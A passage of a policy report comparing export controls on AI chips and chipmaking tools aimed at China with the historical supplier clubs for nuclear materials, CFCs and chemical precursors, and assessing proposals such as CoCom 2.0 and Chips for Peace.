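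Chinese toolmakers are a better example. Bernstein, a broker, estimates that their share of tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. Fear of losing foreign suppliers probably helped, though Chinese factories were also buying ASML machines in record proportions for part of that time. Government money is another explanation. ITIF lists national chip funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The first fund came four years before Washington cut off ZTE, so China clearly wanted its own chip industry anyway. The later increases are consistent with restrictions making China try harder, but three figures can't separate that effect from the rising cost of the technology.

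Beijing's limits on H200 imports support Amodei, because they suggest that China was unwilling to become dependent. Huang could reply that Beijing imposed them only after learning from years of export restrictions not to rely on American suppliers. He may be right, but selling chips to China now would not make Beijing willing to rely on those suppliers again.

Another reason to doubt that Nvidia's sales would hold Huawei back much today is that Huawei's output is limited by memory, yield and tools rather than by demand. Suppose Chinese companies want 3 million chips, Huawei can make 1 million and Nvidia sells them another million. Huawei would still sell everything it makes. It might have to charge less, which would leave it less to invest, but it would not lose orders until it could make more than the other 2 million.

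The effect of tool controls is clearer. Industry insiders estimate that about 40% of the advanced chips made with China's older machines work, compared with the usual 80%, so a factory needs roughly twice as many wafers to produce the same number of working chips. David Dai of Bernstein says Chinese chipmakers "are not able to shrink any more" with their current tools. Even ITIF supports allied controls on the most advanced machines, arguing that it is easier "to control the fishing rod than the fish".

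People who accept those controls still disagree about extending them to older machines. Hindustan Times argues that sales to China pay for the research that keeps Western toolmakers ahead. It also quotes a pseudonymous lithography specialist who expects a ban on servicing to backfire, because a Chinese company could hire ASML's local staff and take ASML's machines apart to learn from them. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, is less worried. According to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is 'Pretty Low'*, he told investors that losing access would give China "a lot more motivation", but that it would still have a very long way to go. He has an interest in telling investors that no rival is close, though an opponent of the bill would gain more by warning that one is.

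Selling chips therefore seems unlikely to slow Chinese chipmaking much, and it immediately gives Chinese AI developers more computing power. Withholding tools has slowed Chinese chipmaking, but it has also helped China's own tool industry grow. How long withholding them remains worthwhile depends mostly on how soon China catches up in lithography, where it is furthest behind.

### Who might want the controls

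American AI developers and cloud companies compete with Chinese ones for scarce chips, so a ban could give them more supply and weaker rivals. The extra supply would be small, because the licences that Washington approved up to May 2026 covered about 880,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 4% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in the year. The licence terms also already protect American buyers. Weaker Chinese competition is probably worth more to a developer such as Anthropic than the extra chips. That does not make Amodei's argument wrong, but he has a commercial interest in the policy, as Huang does.

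Controls also create business for companies that help to enforce them. The rule that H200s must pass through an American laboratory before export gives those laboratories work. Under the Chip Security Act, firms that make location-checking features could gain customers who would otherwise have little reason to pay for them. If Nvidia had to build the feature itself, it would bear the cost, but it might accept that more readily than a ban, since a chip that can report its location is easier to license.

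## Where AI chips differ from nuclear materials, CFCs and precursors

Eight kilograms of plutonium are as useful to a bomb-maker today as they were in 1975, and a tonne of CFC-11 does as much damage to ozone as it did in 1987. But a developer can do more with the same thousand AI chips each year as software improves, so a rule that keeps a capability out of reach now may not do so in two years.

The table compares the four technologies. Its last column gives the effect on a club that wants to deny AI chips to China.

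| | Nuclear materials | CFCs | Precursors | AI chips | Effect on a chip club |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | every tonne | fixed by chemistry | thousands of chips to train a leading model, fewer each year | large numbers help, the yearly fall hurts |
| Makers | few for whole plants, 6 to 59 for each dual-use item | three producers with about 85% | many | one firm at some steps | helps |
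| Stock already sold | keeps for generations | leaks out over decades | stored or used up | still works, but soon a small share of the total | helps keep a lead, hurts otherwise |
| Civil uses | power, research | cooling, sprays, solvents | pesticides, textiles | almost any heavy computing | hurts |
| Use from abroad | no | no | no | yes, by renting | hurts unless the club watches data centres |
| Physical trace | radiation | in the air | in samples | none from the chip, but large sites draw a lot of power | mostly hurts |
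| Substitutes | another route to a bomb | HCFCs, HFCs and others | less efficient methods | weaker chips in larger numbers, better software | hurts |
| Main target | states that had to import | none | states that had to import | a producer and leading AI power | mostly hurts |
| What outsiders can get | civil technology under safeguards | money and extra time | trade for peaceful uses | licences case by case | hurts |

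### How much a buyer needs

The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg for plutonium and 25 kg of uranium-235, the fissile isotope, for highly enriched uranium. Low-enriched uranium needs further enrichment before it can be used in a bomb, so its figure is 75 kg. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA’s “Significant Quantity”* warns against reading these as the minimum for a bomb, but adds that the agency still uses them. An exporter can therefore compare a shipment with a fixed number. Precursors are similar, because chemistry determines how much of each one is needed to make a tonne of a given agent.

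Nobody can give such a number for AI chips. Training a leading model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs, according to Barnett's *The Closing Window* (2026). (Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI development.) But developers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so the same capability takes less computing power each year. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a threefold reduction per year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024. Chip performance per dollar also rises by a factor of about 1.3 each year.

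In the earlier example of a product with 100 units of world output, a club with 90 of them could deny a buyer who needed 20, because outsiders made only 10. Suppose the buyer's need now falls to a third each year. After one year it is 6.7 units, which the outsiders can easily supply. The need drops to 10 in less than eight months:

log(20 ÷ 10) ÷ log(3) ≈ 0.63 years

No member has left the club by then, nobody has smuggled a unit, and the outsiders have not expanded.

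Three times a year is only one estimate. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews published estimates ranging from 1.1 to 300 times a year. His best guess is 10, and he gives an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50.

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gets about 1.6 by holding data and model size fixed, which leaves out any gain from better data. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) infers about 3.5 from the length of tasks models can complete. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses only the model that reached each capability level with the least computing power.

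| Estimate | Yearly fall in computing power needed | Time for a need of 20 units to reach 10 | Time for a need of 100 units to reach 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | 18 months | 4.9 years |
| Epoch AI, low end | 2 times | 12 months | 3.3 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 times | 7 months | 1.8 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 4 months | 1 year |
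| MIRI | 60 times | 2 months | 7 months |

A buyer that a club has refused is usually trying to catch up, so MIRI's measure is in some ways the most relevant one. A follower can, for instance, train its model on the output of a stronger one. In an early case that Ho cites, this kept 97% of the stronger model's capability with 3% of the computing power. But such measures are based on very few models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain, Atanasov and colleagues, 2025) tried one, got yearly falls of 2 to 400 times, and called the method "quite unreliable". Ho still thinks a fall of several times a year is likely because different methods all suggest it, which seems a reasonable conclusion from poor evidence.

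Small buyers may gain less than the table suggests, because some of the best-known improvements raise efficiency more in large training runs than in small ones. In one experiment that Ho describes, switching to the design behind today's language models made training 6 times more efficient at one scale and 26 times more efficient at a scale 30 times larger. A developer with few chips would miss much of that gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) raises the possibility that researchers found such methods because they kept getting more chips, and that a developer short of chips would look for methods that suit small runs. If so, denying chips to a developer would encourage research that makes the denial less effective.

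As software improves, fewer chips are needed each year to reach a given capability. That works against a club trying to keep a buyer from one particular danger, such as a model that can help design a weapon. It matters less if the club mainly wants its own developers to stay ahead, because they can use the better software too, and a rival with a thirtieth of their chips has the same disadvantage in computing power as before.

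A shortfall of chips also has a different effect from a shortfall of nuclear material. If a bomb takes 20 units of material, a buyer that gets 10 has no bomb, but a buyer that gets 10 units of chips instead of 20 still has half the computing power, which is worth a great deal. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) similarly argues that having even an old nuclear weapon changes a state's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. Even partial restrictions on chips therefore achieve something, as partial cuts in CFCs did, but they probably can't deny a buyer everything AI can do.

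### Chips already sold

A stockpile of plutonium stays usable for generations, whereas a stockpile of AI chips quickly shrinks relative to the world's total because the world keeps making more and better ones. The combined memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips, the rate at which they can move data in and out of memory, has grown by a factor of 4.1 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If that continued, all the chips in use today would provide about 24% of the total a year from now and 6% after two years. A country that stocked up before the controls would have to keep buying to hold its position, which gives chip suppliers an advantage that no older denial club had.

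The same chips become more useful in absolute terms, though, because they run better software. If the computing power needed for a given task falls to a third each year, then two years from now 10 units of old chips can do what takes 90 units today. So a stockpile soon loses its value in a race with the United States, but its owner can still use it to reach today's capabilities.

Finding chips after a sale is harder than counting new ones. Barnett thinks that once chips have spread widely, reversing that may be nearly impossible. Governments that expect a future ban might also hoard chips, and few would want foreigners counting the ones in their military data centres. For now, relatively few large data centres hold most of the world's AI computing power. But a small share of a fast-growing stock of chips can be enough for a large training run.

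### Many uses, and users far away

An official licensing thiodiglycol in the 1980s could ask whether the customer ran a textile mill. The equivalent question about an AI chip has no lasting answer, because a data centre can use the same chips to recommend products in the morning and train a military model at night. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists abilities that chip controls assume but do not themselves provide: verifying how a buyer uses the chips, detecting diversion through third countries, and stopping buyers from renting equivalent chips or combining weaker ones.

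Wide civil use also makes refusing to sell chips more harmful, because a ban blocks hospitals and online shops along with weapons laboratories. The American rules have tried to limit this harm by exempting most gaming chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) pointed out that gaming chips were becoming powerful enough for the uses the controls were meant to prevent.

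Renting chips has no real parallel in the older cases. An electricity company can pay a foreign plant to enrich its uranium, but the uranium then has to cross a border, where officials can weigh it. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia sends data and gets back a trained model. The weights of the leading open models, including Chinese ones, take up about one terabyte, less than many portable hard drives hold.

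Renting out chips does give a supplier some power that selling them would not. Sastry and colleagues note that whoever holds a chip can shut users out, if necessary by unplugging it. Barnett would therefore have governments restrict chip purchases by small buyers and encourage them to rent instead, which would keep the hardware in a few large data centres where officials can find it.

Customers can easily get around a club that licenses only chip shipments by renting chips instead. But if the club also looks at who uses the data centre, as the American rule of November 2026 does, a rented chip may be easier to govern than a sold one. Either way, cutting off a customer does not recover a model the customer has already trained.

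### What leaves a trace

Violations involving any of the older technologies can leave physical evidence. Radiation helps inspectors check nuclear material and can alert customs officers at a port. Scientists used data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace illegal CFC-11 to eastern China, and laboratories identified the mustard gas in an Iraqi bomb. A chip in a shipping container emits nothing that an inspector could measure from outside.

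Smuggling cases therefore depend on paperwork. *5G CATS* (2026), a paper on preventing chip trafficking, describes several:

- In August 2025, prosecutors in Los Angeles charged two people with shipping Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia. The alleged shipments had begun in October 2022.
- On 1 October 2026, police arrested the owner of Earthmade Computer, a Californian server business. The indictment alleges that more than $300 million of servers reached China by a similar route, with false papers about who would use them. Some contained gaming chips.
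- In the three months to July 2025, about $1 billion of Nvidia chips reportedly reached restricted destinations.

Investigators reconstructed the routes months or years later from shipping and payment records. If the Los Angeles charges are right, one route stayed open for nearly three years.

Large data centres are much easier to see. By Sastry and colleagues' figures, a system with eight H100s draws 10.2 kilowatts, so 20,000 of these chips need more than 25 megawatts before cooling. They also need a building the size of several football fields and a grid connection that a power company has to approve. But 750 H100s, about the threshold in the American rule on renting, draw just under 1 megawatt, and a firm could hide them inside an ordinary factory. Finding a data centre also does not reveal what its chips are computing.

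Chips are also easy to count at the factory. Epoch AI, working from outside the companies, estimated that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's chips in the third quarter of 2026. Few governments supplied such figures for CFCs. Chips are separate items made in a small number of plants, so a club that controlled those plants could record each one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites researcher Mauricio Baker's argument that verifying AI agreements could be manageable if governments concentrate on hardware and prepare the methods in advance. Outsiders currently have a fair idea of how many chips exist but know much less about where they are.

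### Substitutes

Good substitutes helped the Montreal Protocol because its members wanted people to stop using CFCs. Substitutes weaken a club that tries to deny buyers a technology, because a buyer that finds one no longer needs the club. The club's refusal to sell also gives buyers a reason to look for substitutes.

No other kind of product can replace an advanced AI chip, but China can use more of its own weaker chips, as Huawei does in its large systems. At the performance DeepSeek measured for Huawei's 910C, a buyer would need five of these chips to match three H100s. The five chips would also use more electricity and have more connections that can fail. This is more like Pakistan's switch from plutonium to enriched uranium than a refrigerator maker's switch to a new coolant, because the buyer achieves the same goal by a harder method.

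For now, the harder route also depends on memory and working dies, which are scarce in China. Huawei therefore cannot make weaker chips in unlimited numbers, and controls on those inputs limit the substitute too. That limit could weaken if developers learn to train one model across many small sites, because scattered chips, including smuggled ones, would then be more useful. Barnett notes that leading AI companies and smaller groups keep publishing research on this kind of training.

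Better software is the other substitute, and the hardest to control. Once someone publishes a method that halves the number of chips a developer needs, every buyer on the blacklist can copy it free of charge.

### A buyer that is also a producer

Iraq, Libya and Pakistan had to import what the clubs refused them, and they could do little to retaliate against the suppliers. China makes about 3% of the world's AI computing power, and it and the United States are the two leading developers of AI. If China's chip industry grows, it could supply both China and other countries that the club refuses.

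China can also retaliate. Sastry and colleagues report that it answered the first chip controls with export restrictions on raw materials for chipmaking. According to Park, some Japanese policymakers and business leaders worried that following the United States would provoke China and harm companies with many Chinese customers. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that the United States has more at stake in the security contest with China than its partners in Europe and East Asia do, and less at stake in trade. CoCom's members quarrelled even though the Soviet Union was much less important to those economies than China is.

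The nuclear club had the advantage of including both superpowers. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals in 1975, but neither wanted more nuclear-armed states, and both took part in the London talks. With chips, the United States leads the controls and China is their target. Barnett suggests that an agreement between the two countries could still be the basis for restraining AI, with each bringing in its allies. Such an agreement would have a different aim from the current controls, since it would also bind American developers.

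China's size does help the club in one way, because China wants millions of chips, more than smugglers and suppliers outside the club can yet provide together. Even imperfect controls can therefore leave it with far fewer chips than it would otherwise buy. A small weapons programme, by contrast, could get what it needs from leaks that a supplier would barely notice.

### Conditions a buyer can meet

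The older clubs could tell most buyers what they had to do and what they would get in return. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) explains that the IAEA was founded both to promote civil nuclear energy and to check that nobody diverts it to weapons. A country that accepted safeguards could usually import a reactor. A chemical company could usually get its precursors if it showed that it made pesticides, and developing countries that gave up CFCs got money and extra time to do so.

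A Chinese company cannot qualify for Nvidia's best chips by accepting inspections. Even the weaker H200 needs case-by-case approval, and the United States, as the leading supplier, takes a share of the proceeds. Under the ozone treaty, by contrast, rich members paid latecomers to cooperate.

The controls also are not based on a rule that other governments have agreed to. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, calls them the beginnings of a "de facto" non-proliferation regime for leading AI chips. "De facto" is accurate because no treaty governs who may own an AI chip, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which most states eventually accepted, made safeguards a condition of nuclear trade. *Hard Then, Harder Now* observes that China is neither a member of the Wassenaar Arrangement nor a target its members have agreed on.

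A club can refuse exports without such a norm, as CoCom did for 45 years without Soviet consent. But Malaysia has no treaty obligation to check who uses the chips in its data centres, whereas Resolution 1540 obliges every state to control exports of materials for weapons of mass destruction. When Washington reopened H200 sales, its partners could call this inconsistent but could not cite a common rule it had broken.

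AI has produced nothing comparable to the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which people often use to explain the nuclear norm. Käte Hamburger Kolleg Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* says it is too simple to claim that the shock of the bombings persuaded leaders to stop proliferation. The London group first met thirty years after the bombings, and its members did not agree on full-scope safeguards until 1992, which supports that caution. The chip controls are only four years old, so it would be early to conclude that they can never rest on a shared rule, although the nuclear suppliers already had a treaty when they first met.

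### Is a chip like uranium?

Sastry and colleagues make the most careful case for the comparison. They argue that governments can control computing power more easily than data, algorithms or skilled people, for four reasons:

- Large data centres are easy to detect.
- Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it.
- Chips and their performance can be measured.
- A few firms dominate several steps of production.

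Supply is more concentrated for chips than for nuclear goods, which makes chips better suited to control by a supplier club. Some steps in chipmaking depend on a single manufacturer, while each dual-use item on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59.

Enriching uranium has been compared with training a model, because both are slow and expensive and can serve peaceful or harmful ends. In this analogy, the chip is more like a centrifuge than like uranium, since it does the processing. The comparison with centrifuges is a good one, because a state with half as many centrifuges needs about twice as long to enrich enough uranium for a bomb, and a developer with half as many chips needs about twice as long for the same training run. In both cases, withholding machines mainly delays the work.

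*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that governments should treat advanced chips as they treat enriched uranium, and that export controls have helped make catastrophes with weapons of mass destruction rare. The record of the nuclear and chemical clubs offers only modest support for the second claim, because it is hard to separate the effect of their controls from other causes.

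One of the main replies, published in AI Frontiers, argues that AI has no input as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium, that smuggling has already spread advanced chips, and that the dominance of a few firms is temporary. On this view, an export cartel works only if its members control something others can't get elsewhere.

The nuclear club would also count as a failure if supplier controls had to be complete to succeed. Uranium ore comes from many countries, and Pakistan enriched its own uranium with parts it bought abroad. The suppliers still made the route to a bomb slower and more expensive where they could. Smuggling likewise shows that the chip controls leak, but it doesn't show that they have no effect.

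The critics have a stronger case about the models themselves, and Sastry and colleagues concede much of it. A published bomb design has often not been enough to make a bomb, because a state still needs the nuclear material. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, someone with moderate skill can run the model without repeating the training. A single copy needs perhaps a few dozen chips or fewer, so a buyer could still use the model even if a club blocked every large shipment the buyer ordered. Serving millions of people takes thousands of chips, however, and running models already uses more of the world's AI computing power than training them does. Blocking large shipments would therefore limit how widely the buyer could use the model.

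The two sides are closer on what controls can achieve. AI Frontiers accepts that controls give the controlling country some time before competitors catch up, and Sastry and colleagues expect them to influence "not whether but *when*" others get a capability. The two sides disagree more about how to use that time. Sastry and colleagues would build defences against dangerous systems before many people can train them. AI Frontiers mentions extending a technological lead or gaining market share, and would put the diplomatic effort into standards for particular uses of AI.

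## Proposals for a chip supplier club, measured against the precedents

In May 2022, five months before the United States restricted chip sales to China, Wolf and Weinstein (2022) proposed a new export-control club of "techno-democracies". The United States and its allies had just agreed on controls against Russia after the invasion of Ukraine, and Wolf and Weinstein wanted to make that cooperation permanent before it faded. Members would decide together which goods, uses and customers to control to address problems the existing regimes can't, such as China's use of civilian technology for its military.

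To join, a government would need the legal power to control goods not on the existing regimes' lists and to aim those controls at a particular country. It would also have to hire more technical specialists and align its licensing with the other members'. In return, most American extraterritorial controls would stop applying to exports from its territory. Wolf and Weinstein leave the choice of founders open and propose no voting rule.

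CSIS, a Washington think tank, has published several variants of the idea. *Wa, Wa, Wassenaar!* (William Reinsch) favours a separate "mini-regime" for each technology, limited to the few countries that make it. *Optimizing U.S. Export Controls for Critical and Emerging Technologies* (Reinsch, Denamiel and Schleich) proposes a broader regime that would also coordinate governance and investment. *Establishing a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* (Benson and Mouradian) would add investment screening and joint industrial strategy. A wider agenda gives members more to bargain with but also more to disagree about.

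A more definite 2026 proposal, Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, calls for a "CoCom 2.0" of the United States, Japan, the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea and Taiwan, which would start with chipmaking tools and later cover the rest of the supply chain. Two bills in Congress would support it. The STRIDE Act would require the State Department to seek common export controls with allies, and the MATCH Act would impose American controls on allies that did not agree. The first CoCom was also backed by a threat, since a 1951 law let the United States end aid to countries that allowed forbidden exports to the Soviet bloc.

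### Chips for Peace

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes a larger bargain. Members would make their AI developers meet common safety standards, share the benefits of AI with poorer members, and deny non-members dangerous systems and the means to build them. The United States and its democratic allies would form the core, but most states willing to accept all three commitments could join.

An international body would publish standards, and each government would write them into its own law. The body's experts would inspect, members would review one another, and powerful members would use their own intelligence to find violations. A state that broke the rules could lose its membership and, with it, access to advanced chips and models.

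| | Wolf and Weinstein | CoCom 2.0 | Chips for Peace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | export denial | export denial | export denial, plus safety rules at home |
| Founders | left open | six named suppliers | the United States and democratic allies |
| Offer to newcomers | exemption from most American extraterritorial rules | trade terms and market access | a share of AI's benefits |
| Checks | coordinated enforcement | each government's own enforcement | inspections, peer review, intelligence |
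| Decisions | no voting rule | no voting rule | negotiated standards, no voting rule |

A treaty to register or cap large clusters of AI chips, whoever owned them, would be closer to production restraint. Barnett's suggested agreement between the United States and China would be a step toward this. Foundation for American Innovation's *The MATCH Act Is the Missing Piece* (2026) says the United States has roughly 75% of the world's AI computing power and China has 15%. On those figures, if everyone except China halved their computing power, the world total would fall by 42.5%.

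A cut of that size would have been a good start with CFCs, because every tonne did the same harm. With AI, the danger may come from the most capable system, and 15% of the world's computing power could be enough to train it. A cap on clusters would therefore need nearly every large owner of chips to take part, much as export denial needs nearly every supplier.

### Winning over the Dutch

The Netherlands has the position in chipmaking tools that France had in nuclear exports. Japan would have little reason to hold back its lithography machines if the Dutch company ASML kept selling its own. Rogowsky (2026) proposes a "Tech Control Alliance" built on the G7, with common lists and shared licence data, but the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan are not in the G7. CoCom 2.0 includes all three.

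Kissinger won France over with a veto, protection for existing contracts and confidential meetings. The MATCH Act relies on a deadline instead. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament in November that "the Netherlands will not have its policies dictated to it," according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that his government says it prefers voluntary cooperation and case-by-case licensing. The Dutch might therefore accept terms like those France got.

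A club could also give the Dutch some protection, because China would find it harder to punish six suppliers at once. Rogowsky notes that the Dutch worry about being the only European Union country openly restricting China, and so the only target for retaliation. Their worry is reasonable, since in 2025 China retaliated against the chip company Nexperia after the Dutch government, partly under American pressure, took back control of it. The resulting shortages shut Honda plants in Mexico, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*.

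### Equal rules for rivals

Common rules for toolmakers would remove many of the differences that American companies complain about, but a common control list would not be enough if members licensed exports differently. Allen and Goldston point out that American officials generally presume they will refuse chip licences for China, while Reuters reported in 2023 that Japan would not take that approach to its tool controls. Wolf and Weinstein would therefore make a common licensing policy a condition of membership.

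CoCom 2.0 would begin with chipmaking tools, which would leave Washington free to approve Nvidia's sales to China while asking ASML to give up its sales there. Chips for Peace is fairer as written, because it covers chips and rented computing power and also applies safety rules to American developers. But O'Keefe admits that governments may be lenient with their national champions and would find it harder to regulate their own AI projects than private ones.

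### Meeting through a deadlock

The London nuclear group stopped meeting for more than thirteen years, leaving its work on dual-use items undone. None of these proposals would reliably prevent a chip club from lapsing in the same way. Reinsch's mini-regimes would help somewhat, because a dispute over quantum computers need not stop talks on chipmaking tools. Wolf and Weinstein would start by writing down what the allies had already agreed about Russia, which would at least give members some routine work. The STRIDE Act could make American officials seek a meeting, but other governments could still decline to attend.

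Another option is to repair the existing regimes. *Reforming Export Control Regimes* recommends regular reviews and forward-looking risk assessments. This would keep the regimes' wide membership, but also Russia's veto in the Wassenaar Arrangement. Reinsch notes that Wassenaar has no procedure for expelling a member and that other members would probably object, so "Wassenaar minus one" might end up losing three or four members.

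### Reasons for outsiders to join

CSIS's *Toward a New Multilateral Export Control Regime* would bring in Singapore and Israel, which have sizeable chip industries but do not belong to Wassenaar. Exemption from American extraterritorial rules could attract such countries, but it would be a weaker incentive for a country like Malaysia, which a club needs mainly to monitor the data centres on Malaysian territory.

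O'Keefe would offer such a country more, including subsidised use of leading models, computing capacity to run them, and cash. He wants the recipients to help design the terms from the beginning. The package resembles the fund that helped bring China and India into the Montreal Protocol, but he acknowledges that a state could accept chips or model weights and then leave. Rented computing power would be safer, because the supplier can cut it off.

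Kilcrease and Gertz, of the Center for a New American Security, suggest another incentive to join in a proposal about older kinds of chips. Governments would sign a binding agreement to exclude Chinese chips from their public purchasing while keeping it open to one another's suppliers. The purpose is to reduce dependence on China rather than to deny exports or restrain production. But each new member would add a market, so joining would become more attractive as the group grew, as it did under the ozone treaty's trade bans.

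### CoCom 2.0 from founding to widening

If Washington offered the Dutch a veto and protected ASML's existing contracts, a club could probably form, but ASML would go on servicing the 300 or more machines it has in China. IO+ reports that two Chinese memory makers, CXMT and YMTC, have stockpiled enough machines for three years of expansion. A ban on new machines alone might therefore not start to hold them back until late 2029. Without ASML's maintenance, IO+ reports, the share of working chips at Chinese factories would begin to fall within 12 to 18 months. Protecting the contracts is the concession most likely to win the Dutch over, but it would rule out ending maintenance, the measure likely to work fastest.

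Slow negotiations would give China more time to stockpile equipment. Japan and the Netherlands announced controls in March 2023 but did not enforce them until July and September, respectively. Allen and Goldston cite Chinese customs data showing that imports of chipmaking equipment reached $5 billion in June and July that year, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. The MATCH Act would allow up to 240 days for talks, longer than either delay.

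The first breach might come from a company that moves production abroad. When Japan tightened licensing of certain chemicals for South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms began making them at subsidiaries in South Korea. Just Security's proposal contains a possible remedy. Taiwan has agreed, in a trade deal with the United States, to write the foreign direct product rule into its own law, and other members could do the same. Their controls could then cover foreign plants that use their technology.

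A breach by the United States would be much harder to handle. Imagine that a president, as part of a deal with Beijing, lets American companies sell a tool the club has restricted, much as Trump reopened sales of the H200. ASML would ask for the same freedom, and its government would have little reason to refuse. The other members could not expel the country that designs nearly all the leading AI chips. (Expulsion, the main penalty in Chips for Peace, has the same weakness. It might frighten Malaysia, but a club that expelled the Netherlands would lose its hold on EUV machines.)

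CoCom 2.0 would probably fail at this point. It might keep meeting, but each government would go back to deciding for itself. Just Security says only that the American executive must show the political will to make the controls last. O'Keefe expects allies to want procedures that "check the unilateral impulses of more powerful member states", but he does not say what they would be. The Australia Group requires members to consult before approving an export that another member has refused. A similar rule would be a modest start if Washington accepted it.

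If the club survived, widening it would bring in more suppliers with less in common. Reinsch warns that although few countries make the most advanced chips and tools, many more may make other technologies. China could eventually become the most important supplier outside the club. The nuclear group admitted China in 2004, but a club founded to keep tools from China could hardly do the same without changing its purpose. O'Keefe concedes that an independent Chinese chip industry would seriously weaken Chips for Peace unless it let China in.

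### Could the United States act alone?

Washington may not need a club for AI chips, because it can already set and change the terms of sale without a foreign government's consent. The Foundation for American Innovation credits the export controls with helping to build the large American lead in computing power, despite smuggling. American spending on data centres must explain much of that lead too. Still, the trade deal with Taiwan suggests Washington can sometimes get the foreign rules it wants by negotiating with one government at a time.

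Vaughan and Feng (2022), in *Washington's Multilateral Export Control Impasse*, doubted that a new CoCom could hold together, because China trades far more with American allies than the Soviet Union did and threatens many of them less directly. Three months later, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict exports of chipmaking tools. But after four years there is still no formal club, so their doubt was at least partly justified.

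The case for acting alone is weaker for tools. Reinsch quotes a former Commerce Department official who compared unilateral controls to "damming half the river". Foreign toolmakers can also escape American law by replacing their American parts, though the December 2024 rule makes that difficult by counting almost any chip as American.

Other governments can also copy the method. In September 2025 the United States extended its blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Two weeks later China claimed authority over foreign goods containing Chinese rare earths, according to CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*. In April 2026 China also gave itself the power to forbid companies operating there from obeying foreign extraterritorial rules it considers unjustified. ASML could therefore break Chinese law by following American law. Just Security argues that a club would remove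 this pretext for retaliation, because ASML would be following Dutch law. China could still retaliate, as it did over Nexperia.

Rules made by one government can also disappear quickly, as the AI Diffusion Rule did within months. A club would make such reversals harder only if the United States had made its partners a promise it was reluctant to break.

### Would a club speed up Chinese production?

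ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argued in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of competing machines, according to Zhang. He has also warned that a full ban on servicing could cost ASML 14–15% of its revenue, so he has reason to stress the danger. The Dutch government shares his concern.

When the United States acts alone, Japanese and European toolmakers can take sales from American ones. A club would largely stop that, but it would also leave Chinese factories with fewer foreign suppliers and so give Chinese toolmakers more customers. The better the club worked, the more customers Chinese toolmakers would gain.

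China still wanted its own chip industry despite open trade. When it launched a national chip project in the 1990s, Japanese, Dutch and German companies quickly sold it equipment, sometimes before American officials had decided whether to license American firms to do the same.

The danger is greatest for tools that Chinese companies can almost make already, because a ban on them costs Western firms sales and delays China only briefly. It is smaller for lithography, where China is furthest behind. This favours a short list of controlled machines and regular reviews to remove the ones China has learned to make.
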